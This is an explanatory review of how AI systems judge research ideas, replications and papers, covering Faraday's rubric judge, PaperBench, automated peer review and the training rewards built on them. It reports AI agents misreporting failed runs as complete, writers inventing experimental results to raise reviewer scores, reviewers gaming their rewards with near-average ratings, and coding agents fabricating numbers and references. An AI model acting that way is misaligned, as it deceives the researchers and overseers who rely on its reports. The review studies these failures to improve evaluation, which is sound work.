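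No experts assessed these plans. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the criteria, measured how many of them the question revealed and scored the plans on the benchmarks. In a three-way comparison, another language model chose the model trained on Wang and colleagues' data 58.1% of the time and the one trained on an older rubric dataset 28.2% of the time. They did not run the same comparison against the dataset with 31.3% overlap, so it's unclear how much the cleaner separation helps.

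A rubric drawn from a paper also favours that paper's solution. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Proves You Wrong* that scoring an idea against a later paper rewards a model for rediscovering the one approach that researchers happened to take. Their benchmark instead requires each proposal to state in advance which observation would prove it wrong. This makes a proposal much easier to test, though someone still has to decide whether the test is worth running.

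### Predicting which experiment will work

The comment *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that AI could far exceed human research taste. It estimates that the best researchers may learn about ten times as much per experiment as researchers at the 90th percentile, despite having nearly the same brains and experience, and concludes that human taste is probably far from its limit. In reply, Ryan Greenblatt suggested training on outcomes instead of opinions.

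Greenblatt replied that training models to have very good taste may be tricky but doesn't seem that hard, because developers can train them to predict experimental results. A model can learn from tens of thousands of experiments, which would be really hard for a person, and each result gives it relatively clean feedback. A developer could then skip experiments with predictable results and run the ones likely to be most informative.

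There is evidence that models can learn to pick out better research ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The models read descriptions with the results removed and predicted which method did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Leading models did no better than guessing. After training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding relevant papers got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right.

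On 45 harder pairs about language models, the system got 29 right, compared with 22 for the majority vote of five experts. Experts evidently find this difficult too, though 45 pairs is a small sample. The most demanding test used 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, each of which researchers had spent over 100 hours carrying out. The system got 21 right, which is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

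Much smaller models can also learn the task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the trained models scored at most 49% on leaderboards outside language processing. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so a model that picked one idea at random and kept to it when the order was swapped would have scored about 50%.

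The judge's stated reasons can be poor even when its answers are right. Mule and colleagues rewarded one model mainly for correct predictions, and partway through training it stopped giving reasons. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version often justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

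Newer models are better at predicting experimental results, even without special training. In *TasteVal* (2026), models predict the score of a proposed experiment. The best models have closed half the gap between the error of a simple baseline that repeats the last score and the lowest error any predictor could achieve. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

Unlike these studies, *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose ideas and then ran the proposed experiments. The model suggests changes to the recipe for training a small language model, and the gain is the resulting reduction in loss. Measuring every suggestion would have been far too expensive, because at 45 GPU-hours per run, 25,600 suggestions would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

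Instead, a second language model predicts each gain from the results of 100 real experiments. Its predictions become the rewards, with a bonus for unusual ideas and a lower reward for repeats. The researchers periodically test some of the ideas that the predictor rates highest and add the real results to its input. The new results matter because training pushes the first model toward ideas that the predictor overrates. With a fixed set of results, the predictor eventually ranked ideas worse than chance.

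On training recipes that the model had not seen, real runs gave these average gains, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text:

| Source of the suggestions | Average gain | Share that made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| The same model, shown 300 past results | 4.0 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6-sol, shown 300 past results | 6.2 | 29.6% |
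| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 39.2% |

This is the best evidence that training a model with a judge of ideas can improve the model's own ideas, because the final score comes from experiments. But the trained model's advantage over GPT-6-sol is less consistent than it looks from the averages. In direct comparisons with the version of GPT-6-sol that saw past results, the trained model won only 51.7% of the time. Its average was higher because its gains were larger, but more of its suggestions did harm than GPT-6-sol's.

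The method makes measured rewards much cheaper, which answers part of Patel's worry about expensive experiments, but someone still has to choose the measure.

### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

Models that had learned good taste from the literature might propose roughly the kind of work that researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing over 90,000 proposals from six models with papers from 2026. The models could search papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science.

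Human papers also differ from one another, so Zhong and colleagues first measured how closely the 2026 papers matched each other. The proposals matched those papers about 26% as closely in the work they cited and 18% as closely in their ideas. Neither giving models a map of the field nor collecting up to 17 times as many proposals closed the gap.

The models found problems and motivations far more often than specific approaches. For example, one 2026 paper dealt with a network made of many "experts", parts that take time to load from memory. It retrained the network to reuse the experts it had just loaded. For the same problem, Qwen3.8-27B proposed leaving the network unchanged and adding software to predict which experts to load next. Another of the model's proposals did suggest retraining.

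Some of this difference is natural, since human papers also share problems much more often than approaches. Matching is a poor measure of quality, too. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet reviewers gave it by far the lowest ratings. The stronger evidence is therefore the review itself, in which 11 reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which:

| Rating out of 100 | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
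|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The proposals were nearly as well presented as the papers, but reviewers thought they were much less likely to succeed. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, averaging 46.6 for expected success. Few of these therefore look like good ideas that the research community missed.

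The true gap may be smaller. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers came from AI, and they may have marked the proposals down for it. Researchers also usually drop an idea when its first experiments fail, so the papers had been filtered in a way the proposals had not. And most of the six models are small or cheap, well behind the strongest of 2026. Proposals from one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success.

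### Why ranking papers is easier than proposing ideas

A model that can judge research ideas may still not propose good ones, just as someone who can tell good chess moves from bad ones may not find the best move. A judge is given the candidate ideas, while a model proposing research also has to find the details that make an idea work.

A judge can help by picking the best of several proposals, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose that proposals vary in quality along a bell curve, and so do the judge's scores. If the judge orders a random pair correctly with probability $p$, its scores have a correlation of

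$$\rho = \sin\left(\pi\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

with true quality. Like the luckiest of eight reruns, the best of eight proposals is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the judge's favourite is about $1.42\rho$ above it. A judge that is right 77% of the time gains 1.07 standard deviations this way, and one that is right 64% of the time gains 0.61. That is a real improvement, but the favourite still comes from the same eight proposals. If none of them contains a good approach, even a perfect judge can't find one.

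Reinforcement learning can do more than selection because it changes which proposals the model writes. But GRPO only reinforces attempts the model has made, so it too depends on the model occasionally proposing good approaches. For example, GRPO could reinforce the idea of retraining the network to reuse its experts, since Qwen3.8-27B already proposes it sometimes.

Accuracy on past papers also overstates how well a judge would do at this job. The citation pairs differ widely in citations by design. When Mule and colleagues sorted their pairs by the gap in performance, their best model got 86% right on pairs with a medium gap and 71% on pairs with a small one. Eight proposals written by one model for the same prompt are likely to be even closer in quality.

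Published papers also mostly describe ideas that worked, so a judge trained on them learns to tell successful ideas from very successful ones. For new proposals, the more important question is whether the idea works at all. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 70% of the untrained model's suggestions made the language model worse. Judges have trouble telling ideas that work from ideas that don't. *rTaste* (2026) cites work showing that, when asked whether proposals are sound, language models are strongly biased towards approving them, and that their agreement with experts is only partial or, on AI safety proposals, little better than chance. It also describes a study in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

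## Can a judge score a whole experiment, code included?

Once an experiment has been run, a judge can check the code and logs and rerun parts of it. It needs to do this because agents often misreport their results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study of ten models in the agent program Claude Code, where three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

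Falck and colleagues trained a model called Faraday to replicate figures. Faraday learned from a judge that can open and run code, and they documented the training in enough detail to follow it from the task to the final tests.

### The replication task

Replica, a collection by Falck and colleagues, has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers published between 1990 and 2026, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry and weather forecasting. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a results figure and its caption and blanks out the figure. The researchers then check the task by hand.

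Besides the paper, the model gets the missing figure's caption, internet access and one seventh of an H200 processor for its 60 minutes. It has to run real experiments and write up what it did. It may not download the original paper or use code derived from it. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power, so the instructions are to run the most faithful smaller version that fits. Deciding what to shrink is a large part of the work. For example, an experiment with fewer random seeds usually still tests the claim, but one without the component that the figure is about does not.

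Faraday started as Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It plans the experiment, hands the programming to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reads the results and decides what to do next. Codex ran on the small GPT-5.4 mini for most of the training and on GPT-5.5 later. Only Faraday's weights change in training, so the reward mostly teaches decisions about research and not programming. (Falck and colleagues also see this as a weaker model overseeing a stronger one.)

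### How the judge reaches a score

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task without access to the hidden figure, so each rubric focuses on the paper's claim instead of details like axis ranges. Faraday never has access to the rubric.

One task comes from a paper on how language models learn facts. The original experiment trained a small model on invented biographies and then taught it about new people. The missing figure shows that the model quickly forgets the original people and only slowly learns the new ones, and that mixing in the original biographies partly prevents the forgetting.

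| Dimension | What earns a high score on this task |
|---|---|
| Visual match | Three panels with the right curves in each |
| Claim | Fast forgetting, slow learning, and less forgetting when the old data is mixed in |
| Implementation | A model trained on invented biographies, with separate losses for old and new people |
| Effort | Rerunning when the curves look wrong, and running the mixed-data version as its own experiment |
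| Integrity | Following the rules and not cheating |

An attempt that combines old and new people in one loss gets about 0.5 for implementation, and one that trains a public model on unrelated text gets zero. An attempt that fails to reproduce part of the claim can still score well on that dimension if it clearly reports which part failed.

The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex. It has ten minutes to review the code, its history, the full record of the attempt and the original figure. It scores each dimension from 0 to 1, and the reward is the unweighted average. Integrity makes up only a fifth of the reward, but under the rubrics, made-up curves also get zeros on other dimensions.

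The judge has ten minutes, while an attempt can take an hour, so it can rerun a short script or part of an experiment but usually not the whole thing. Its score therefore depends heavily on how well it reads code.

### Averaging scores and spreading credit

The judge gives somewhat different scores when it grades the same attempt twice, and GRPO treats those differences as differences in quality. Averaging $m$ independent scores divides the variance of this random error by $m$. Suppose the quality of attempts in a group and the judge's error both have a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise then makes up 50% of the variance in the rewards with one score per attempt, 25% with three, and 11% with eight.

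Falck and colleagues measured the real noise by taking 16 groups of eight attempts and scoring every attempt eight times. They compared their rubric judge with a plain judge, the same coding agent with one fixed prompt for every task. The plain judge needed eight scores per attempt to get the noise as low as the rubric judge did with three, which implies that its noise was about 2.7 times as large relative to the real differences between attempts. The rubric saves a lot of judging, but three scores for each of 80 attempts still means 240 judging sessions per update, or 40 hours of judging if each session uses its full ten minutes.

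The judge also divides the credit for each attempt among its turns, which basic GRPO treats alike. A turn is one message from the model along with the commands in it. The judge gives each turn $k$ a weight $u_k$, and the training code rescales these weights to average 1 per token (a word or piece of a word). If turn $k$ has $n_k$ tokens, this means

$$\frac{\sum_k u_k n_k}{\sum_k n_k} = 1$$

Each turn's advantage is then $u_k$ times the advantage of the whole attempt.

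Suppose an attempt has turns of 100, 300 and 100 tokens, and the judge gives the first turn three times as much weight per token as the others. The scaled weights are 2.14, 0.71 and 0.71. If the whole attempt has an advantage of 1.94, the first turn gets an advantage of 4.16 and the other two get 1.39 each. In a bad attempt the advantage is negative, so training discourages the turns with the most weight most strongly. This works only if the judge gives the most weight to the turns that most affected the outcome, for better or worse, and not just to the good ones. In practice, the judge gave more weight to the early and middle turns, and to those that handed work to Codex.

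When Falck and colleagues continued training a late version of Faraday without these weights, the average reward collapsed after about 50 updates. But Faraday's own training used the weights, and three scores per attempt, only from update 491 of 659. The earlier updates used one score per attempt and equal credit, so neither technique was necessary for most of the training. The researchers did not run a similar test of averaging the scores, so the only evidence for averaging is that it reduces noise.

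### What the agreement with experts means

To compare the judge with people, Falck and colleagues had 19 experts rank six attempts at the same figure, for ten different figures. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau (the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders). Six attempts make 15 pairs, so two random rankings agree on 7.5 of them on average.

| Two rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, out of 15 |
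|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two separate runs | 0.66 | 12.5 |
| Plain judge, two separate runs | 0.46 | 11.0 |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 9.8 |
| Rubric judge and an expert | 0.19 | 8.9 |
| Plain judge and an expert | 0.15 | 8.6 |

For every three rankings, the rubric judge agrees with experts on about one more pair than the plain judge does. On pairs where the two judges clearly disagreed, experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but this was not statistically significant ($p = 0.109$). Falck and colleagues said when they announced Faraday that they ran the human study to validate that the judge captures experts' research taste. The results are much stronger evidence that the rubric makes the judge consistent than that it makes the judge accurate.

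A judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. For example, a judge that always ranked attempts by the length of the write-up would give the same ranking on every run, regardless of the quality of the science. Averaging runs can help only a little here. A rough estimate, using the bell-curve model that converts a judge's accuracy on pairs into a correlation, is that averaging infinitely many runs would raise the judge's agreement with an expert from 0.19 to at most about 0.21, if the runs differ only by random noise.

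A judge could also agree with an expert more closely than the 0.30 between two experts. Each expert's ranking partly reflects views that experts share and partly that person's own quirks. A judge that matched the shared part exactly would have no quirks of its own, and under the same rough model its agreement with a single expert would be about 0.47. The rubric judge, at 0.19, therefore has much further to go than the comparison with 0.30 suggests.

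The judge may be better than this on ordinary tasks. Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, and when two judges rank a pair in opposite orders, an expert can agree with only one of them. The judge may also notice things in the code that the experts miss. However, four of the six attempts came from widely separated stages of training, so they probably differed more in quality than eight attempts by the same version of Faraday would, which should make them easier to rank.

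The rubrics may be part of the problem. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics written by language models are consistent within one model but vary a lot between models, and that a bad enough rubric is worse than none. In Replica, a Claude model writes the rubrics and a GPT model applies them.

AI judges of other research work can be consistent and still miss important flaws. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, reports that two AI judges scored 89.7% and 94.9% on a test of how consistently they rated papers. An expert objected that one paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it led to the new method. Two rubric items covered this, but the judge confidently gave the paper good marks on both because it compared its method with several others.

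### Did Faraday get better at replication?

Before training, the Qwen model was the weakest of the agents Falck and colleagues tested, but afterwards the judge rated it the strongest on average.

| Tasks | Compared with | Result | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 242 training tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Beat both on 73% | Rubric judge |
| 68 held-out tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Beat both on 60% | Rubric judge |
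| 20 "imagined" tasks | GPT-5.5 | Won 19 | Rubric judge |
| 8 full-scale experiments | Claude Opus 4.8 | Won 5 | Rubric judge |
| 41 comparisons the judge said Faraday clearly won | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Preferred to both in 29 | Human experts |

The 73% is for tasks that Faraday had already practised about 27 times each, with eight attempts each time. The 60% is more informative. If the three agents were equally good, Faraday would beat both of the others only a third of the time. Its average improvement on the held-out tasks was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

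But Faraday trained on the same judge that decided these contests. If the judge rewards qualities that experts don't value, training could have raised Faraday's scores without improving its research. The judge, Faraday's coding tool and one of the two rivals all run on GPT-5.5. If the judge gives higher scores to code like its own, Claude, the other rival, would be at a disadvantage, though it still scored higher than GPT-5.5 working alone.

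One experiment suggests that Faraday learned more than a few simple rules about what the judge rewards. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the instructions for GPT-5.5 using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final instructions included using the right constants, averaging at least three runs, and not stopping with 40 minutes left, but they barely improved GPT-5.5's score. If simple rules like these explained Faraday's advantage, the score should have risen more. The judge may also reward qualities that are hard to put into words, which could still explain some of the gap.

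The human comparison is the only test in which the judge didn't decide the winner. Experts ranked one attempt each by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5 without knowing which was which. They put Faraday first in 71% of the 41 rankings, when chance would give 33%. But the researchers included only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals. The study shows that experts usually agree with the judge when it scores Faraday well ahead. Falck and colleagues say it can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

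They also read the attempts where Faraday led by the widest margin. In one, the figure showed a neural network that had learned to produce a regular on-off signal. Training failed at first, and Codex tried to build the network by hand instead. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5 working alone pushed the network towards the right answer with extra training signals and then picked a version that looked good. Faraday showed real scientific judgement here, but these attempts were selected because the judge rated them highly. Across all the training tasks, even the judge rated Faraday only about equal to Claude on implementation and integrity. Faraday's advantage was in the effort of its experiments, how well they supported the claim, and how closely the figure matched.

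The imagined tasks were meant to test whether Faraday could go beyond replication. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each of ten papers twice, once with new data and once with a different claim, usually the opposite of the original. Nobody compared the judge with human experts on these tasks. The reversed claims are a particular problem because some may be false. One original paper shows that a correction step in the Adam training method prevents instability, and the rewritten version has a figure in which the step makes no difference. If the original is right, an honestly run experiment should fail to match that figure. The rubric may give credit for admitting this, but it also gives credit for reproducing the claim, so winning 19 of 20 contests is weak evidence of innovation.

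The full-scale experiments allowed up to eight hours and eight processors. Faraday and Claude attempted each experiment once. An agent no better than Claude would win at least five of eight by chance about 36% of the time.

Falck and colleagues estimate that three major machine learning conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year. But some published results don't replicate, and a judge that compares every attempt with the published figure would mark down a correct result when that figure is wrong. They therefore want judges that can detect when a paper is wrong. They avoided most of this problem by choosing famous papers.

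### Grading thousands of small criteria

Faraday's judge assesses each of five dimensions as a whole. The earlier *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) split the assessment into far smaller questions. Its rubrics for 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, about 416 per paper. An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks.

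The criteria form a tree. The lowest-level criteria are questions such as whether the code implements a certain step, whether it ran, and whether the result matches the paper. Each answer scores 0 or 1, and the score at each higher level is a weighted average of the scores directly below it. If matching the result counts for half of a branch, and writing and running the code count for a quarter each, code that runs correctly but gives the wrong result scores 50% on that branch.

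PaperBench reran every attempt on a fresh machine before grading, which separates results the code produces from results the agent typed in. The judge then read the relevant files, up to ten at a time, but could not run anything. For a cheaper version of the benchmark, Starace and colleagues skipped the rerun and graded only the code. One model's scores on the two versions had a correlation of just 0.48, so code that looks right often doesn't give the right results.

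The study also tested the judges against human grades of attempts at five papers. It gave each judge an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. Random guessing scored 0.49. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 at a cost of $66 per attempt, and the larger o1 scored 0.84 at $830. A human expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt. Starace and colleagues concluded that the judge was a reasonable stand-in for a person, though less accurate than an expert. They left tests with deliberately misleading submissions to future work.

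The F1 of 0.83 and the tau of 0.19 aren't directly comparable because they measure performance on different problems. It is often obvious whether a script has run a particular comparison, but deciding which of six imperfect experiments is the best replication requires weighing many such facts. In PaperBench, people set the weights in advance, so the judge doesn't have to weigh the facts itself.

Training with this approach is expensive. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), grading one attempt at each of the 20 papers with GPT-5.4 cost about $832, or $42 per attempt. At that price, grading all the attempts in Faraday's training once would cost about $2.2 million. The rubrics also take several weeks per paper to write, which is too slow for thousands of papers. Falck and colleagues used rubrics that a model can write automatically, without the papers' authors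 and with most of the detail left out.

Agents have improved a lot since PaperBench, where the best one scored 21.0%. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests replication across many sciences, and GPT-6-Astra earns 59% of the available credit on its 93 tasks. But it reaches the 90% needed for a full replication on only 13 of them, and models on average fully replicate 8.6% of tasks. If only full replications were rewarded, then at that average rate all eight attempts in a group would fail at least half the time, and those groups would give GRPO no training signal. So partial credit is still useful for training, even with the best current models.

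Better agents also expose mistakes in the grading. *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether an agent can regenerate a paper's results from its original code and data, which is much easier to check than a replication from scratch. Its maintainers declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when run in a new agent program, but some of that improvement came from correcting grading errors by hand.

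### Giving the judge better evidence

A judge can't rerun an experiment unless the agent has kept what the rerun requires. *Autonomous Research Agents* finds that 83% of published systems release their code but only 38% release random seeds and records of their runs. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a system that makes the agent keep such records. For every result it tries to replicate, the agent must write down where the claim appears in the paper, which data it needs, what the run should produce and how to judge the output. A finished figure or table doesn't count as evidence without a record of the run that produced it. These records make checking easier, but the agent also chooses which results to replicate, so a judge still has to check whether the agent left out the hard ones.

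*Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a checker that compares the code with the paper's claims and then runs the code. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, it plans another run, and it continues until it has checked every claim it can test by running code or has used up its budget. This could catch more problems than a single ten-minute session, but reinforcement learning would have to repeat these extra runs tens of thousands of times.

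Giving the judge an expert's solution can help more. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 85 claims from materials science papers. The judge can explore all the files an agent produced, and it also gets step-by-step instructions from experts for reproducing the claim. The agent never sees these instructions. On 40 attempts, the judge agreed with human experts with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more than small ones. This is good agreement for such complicated work, but in 20% of cases the judge's score was at least two points away from the expert's on a five-point scale.

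Huang and colleagues didn't report what happens without the experts' instructions, but *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) makes that comparison for a narrower task, in which agents write code to convert neuroscience datasets for reuse. Two people's ratings of the same code had a correlation of 0.607. When AI judges had the dataset's paper and published code but no expert solution, their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.25 with a person's. Giving them the solution raised this to about 0.50. Even then, the judges agreed more closely with each other (0.726) than with the people, as two runs of Faraday's judge do. They found most of the problems that people found but also flagged many that people didn't.

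Faraday's judge is somewhere between these two conditions, because it has the original figure but no expert's account of how to produce it. A judge of a model's new research would have neither, like the judge that reached 0.25.

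## Can a judge tell whether a finished paper's claims hold up?

Machine learning conferences publish reviewers' scores for thousands of papers. Developers can train a model to predict those scores and use its predictions as rewards, which makes automated peer review the most readily available research judge. But conference reviewers mostly see only the paper, so a model trained on their scores learns to judge the write-up.

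### How an automated reviewer works

The AI Scientist is a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, built an automated reviewer to score its papers. The reviewer is an ordinary language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, given the guidelines that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gives its human reviewers. It reads the PDF and returns scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, along with strengths, weaknesses and a decision to accept or reject. The system collects five such reviews. A language model then weighs them and makes the final decision, as an area chair does at a conference.

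A paper alone can't show whether its idea is new, so some automated reviewers look up related work first. In *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025), one model writes three questions about the paper's novelty, methods and relation to earlier work, and searches an archive of preprints for answers. The reviewer then reads the answers along with the paper. When the reviewer worked without these answers, another model's rating of its reviews' factual correctness fell from 4.52 to 4.35 out of 5.

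### Agreement with human reviewers

Lu and colleagues compared their reviewer's decisions with real ones from ICLR, another leading conference. They used a 2021 experiment to see how well human reviewers agree with each other, in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

| | Second human committee | Automated reviewer, papers up to 2024 | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
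|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a paper that people accepted | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Accepts a paper that people rejected | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The 2025 papers are the fairer test because the model can't have seen those decisions in training.

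The reviewer matches the human committee at 66%, but it makes the opposite mistakes. If a conference received 1,000 papers and people accepted 320, which is about ICLR's rate, the automated reviewer would accept 266 of those 320 and 354 of the 680 that people rejected. Uniform leniency does no harm in GRPO, so how well the reviewer ranks papers matters more. On the 2025 papers, it ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one only about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

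Even perfect agreement with conference decisions wouldn't show that a judge can tell true claims from false ones. The second NeurIPS committee rejected more than half of the papers that the first accepted, so the decisions depend partly on luck. Human reviewers also weigh novelty, importance and clarity, and they rarely rerun experiments, so they may reject a correct but dull result or accept an exciting one that depends on a bug.

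Average scores have the same problem. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (*CycleResearcher*, 2024) acknowledged that nobody knows a submission's true quality, so they tested their model, CycleReviewer, against the average score from a paper's other reviewers. Its scores were off by 0.92 points on average, compared with 1.16 for an individual human reviewer. They concluded that language models can surpass experts at evaluating research.

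This doesn't follow, because a model can do well on this test by giving every paper a score near the average. Suppose papers' consensus scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each reviewer adds a personal error with a standard deviation of 1.5. A human reviewer's squared error, measured against the average of three other reviewers, would average 3.0. A program that gave every paper the same average score without reading it would average 1.75. Scoring near the average doesn't help with accept-or-reject decisions, where CycleReviewer was right 74.2% of the time, slightly less than an individual reviewer (75.4%).

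### The workshop paper

Lu and colleagues also had human reviewers assess The AI Scientist's work, submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 with the organisers' consent. One got scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the researchers had not withdrawn it. The researchers had already planned to withdraw any AI-written paper. The other two papers did not meet the workshop's standard for acceptance.

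This was a modest achievement. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three typical submissions would have had about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The researchers had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the code did what the paper described. They reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

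### Training on review scores

Weng and colleagues used their reviewer, CycleReviewer, to train a model that writes papers. The writer gets a list of references and produces three complete papers. CycleReviewer scores them, and training makes the writer more likely to produce the best of the three and less likely to produce the worst. The writer invents its experimental results. Weng and colleagues say they allowed this to save time and left real experiments for later work.

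| Papers | Average score from CycleReviewer |
|---|---|
| Writer before reinforcement learning | 5.12 |
| Writer after reinforcement learning | 5.36 |
| Preprints by people | 5.24 |
| Conference papers by people | 5.69 |
| Best of 100 drafts by the trained writer | 7.02 |

The writer ran none of the experiments it reported, yet its best drafts scored well above papers that conferences had accepted. Three human experts read ten of its papers, also chosen by score from a larger set of drafts, and gave them an average of only 4.8. If a reviewer can't distinguish real results from invented ones, a writer has no reason to run experiments.

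Zeng and colleagues trained the reviewer instead. Part of its reward depends on how close its rating $\hat s$ is to the average human rating $s$:

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If $\sigma$ is 1, a rating that is one point off gets a reward of 0.61, and one that is two points off gets 0.14. Many papers have average ratings between 5 and 6, so a model can get high rewards by rating every paper about 6. The model did this when Zeng and colleagues skipped a warm-up stage in which it learns to imitate example reviews. Rewarding only accurate ratings also produced generic reviews, so half of the final reward comes from a second model that compares each review with a reference review.

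Reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings from 0.34 to 0.63 on 472 papers from ICLR 2025. The test papers were spread evenly across the rating scale, which makes them easier to rank than ordinary submissions. *ProReviewer* (2026) trains a reviewer that investigates a paper step by step, but still rewards it partly for agreeing with the average human score.

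A reviewer's comments can also guide revisions directly. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI system revised 30 papers using an automated reviewer's feedback, and the average score of the papers' best versions rose from 5.37 to 6.53. Scores from a second automated reviewer, which gave no feedback, also rose. The study presents this as evidence of genuine improvement. It makes it less likely that the system merely exploited one reviewer's quirks, but both reviewers read only the paper, so both could be rewarding better presentation.

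Presentation can have an effect of about that size. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) raised automated reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 without changing any of the science. Some of this increase is legitimate because, as *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out, clarity is a normal criterion in peer review, but clearer writing doesn't make a result more likely to be true.

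### 117 papers by three agents

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews based on the paper alone with reviews that also used the code and logs. The papers came from three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, from compilers and operating systems to computer vision and privacy. Given only short guidelines, the agents chose their own questions, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. The 117 papers cost about $9 each.

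The paper-only reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system that scores papers on ICLR's scale. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, compared with 5.59 for accepted human papers at ICLR 2025 and 5.34 for rejected ones. By these scores, Claude Code's papers look about as good as a typical human submission.

But the automated reviewer barely separates accepted papers from rejected ones. If its scores follow bell curves, it ranks a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points between the two groups, but conferences base their decisions largely on those scores, so the comparison is a little unfair to the automated reviewer. The automated reviewer's written comments were less favourable to Claude Code than its scores were. In them, it recommended accepting 41% of Claude Code's papers,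 compared with 52% of the human-written papers that ICLR had rejected.

For the second kind of review, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. They were instructed to compare every number in the paper's tables with the saved results, check that the code implemented the method, and look up the references. Two of the researchers also inspected each paper and its files by hand.

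| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments that depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Fabrication was the most serious of the three problems Zhang and colleagues found. One Claude Code paper on compilers claimed results on 87 test programs, but the files supported only 20. A Kimi Code paper on computer vision reported results from a program that generated random numbers around the desired averages.

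Underpowered experiments, such as a test of one model on one small dataset, are too small to support a conclusion. Codex rarely fabricated anything, but it often ran narrow pilot studies and labelled them as pilots. The third problem was a mismatch between plan and execution, for example when an agent planned to compare its method with a rival method but never ran the rival. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, and spent the least time on its papers.

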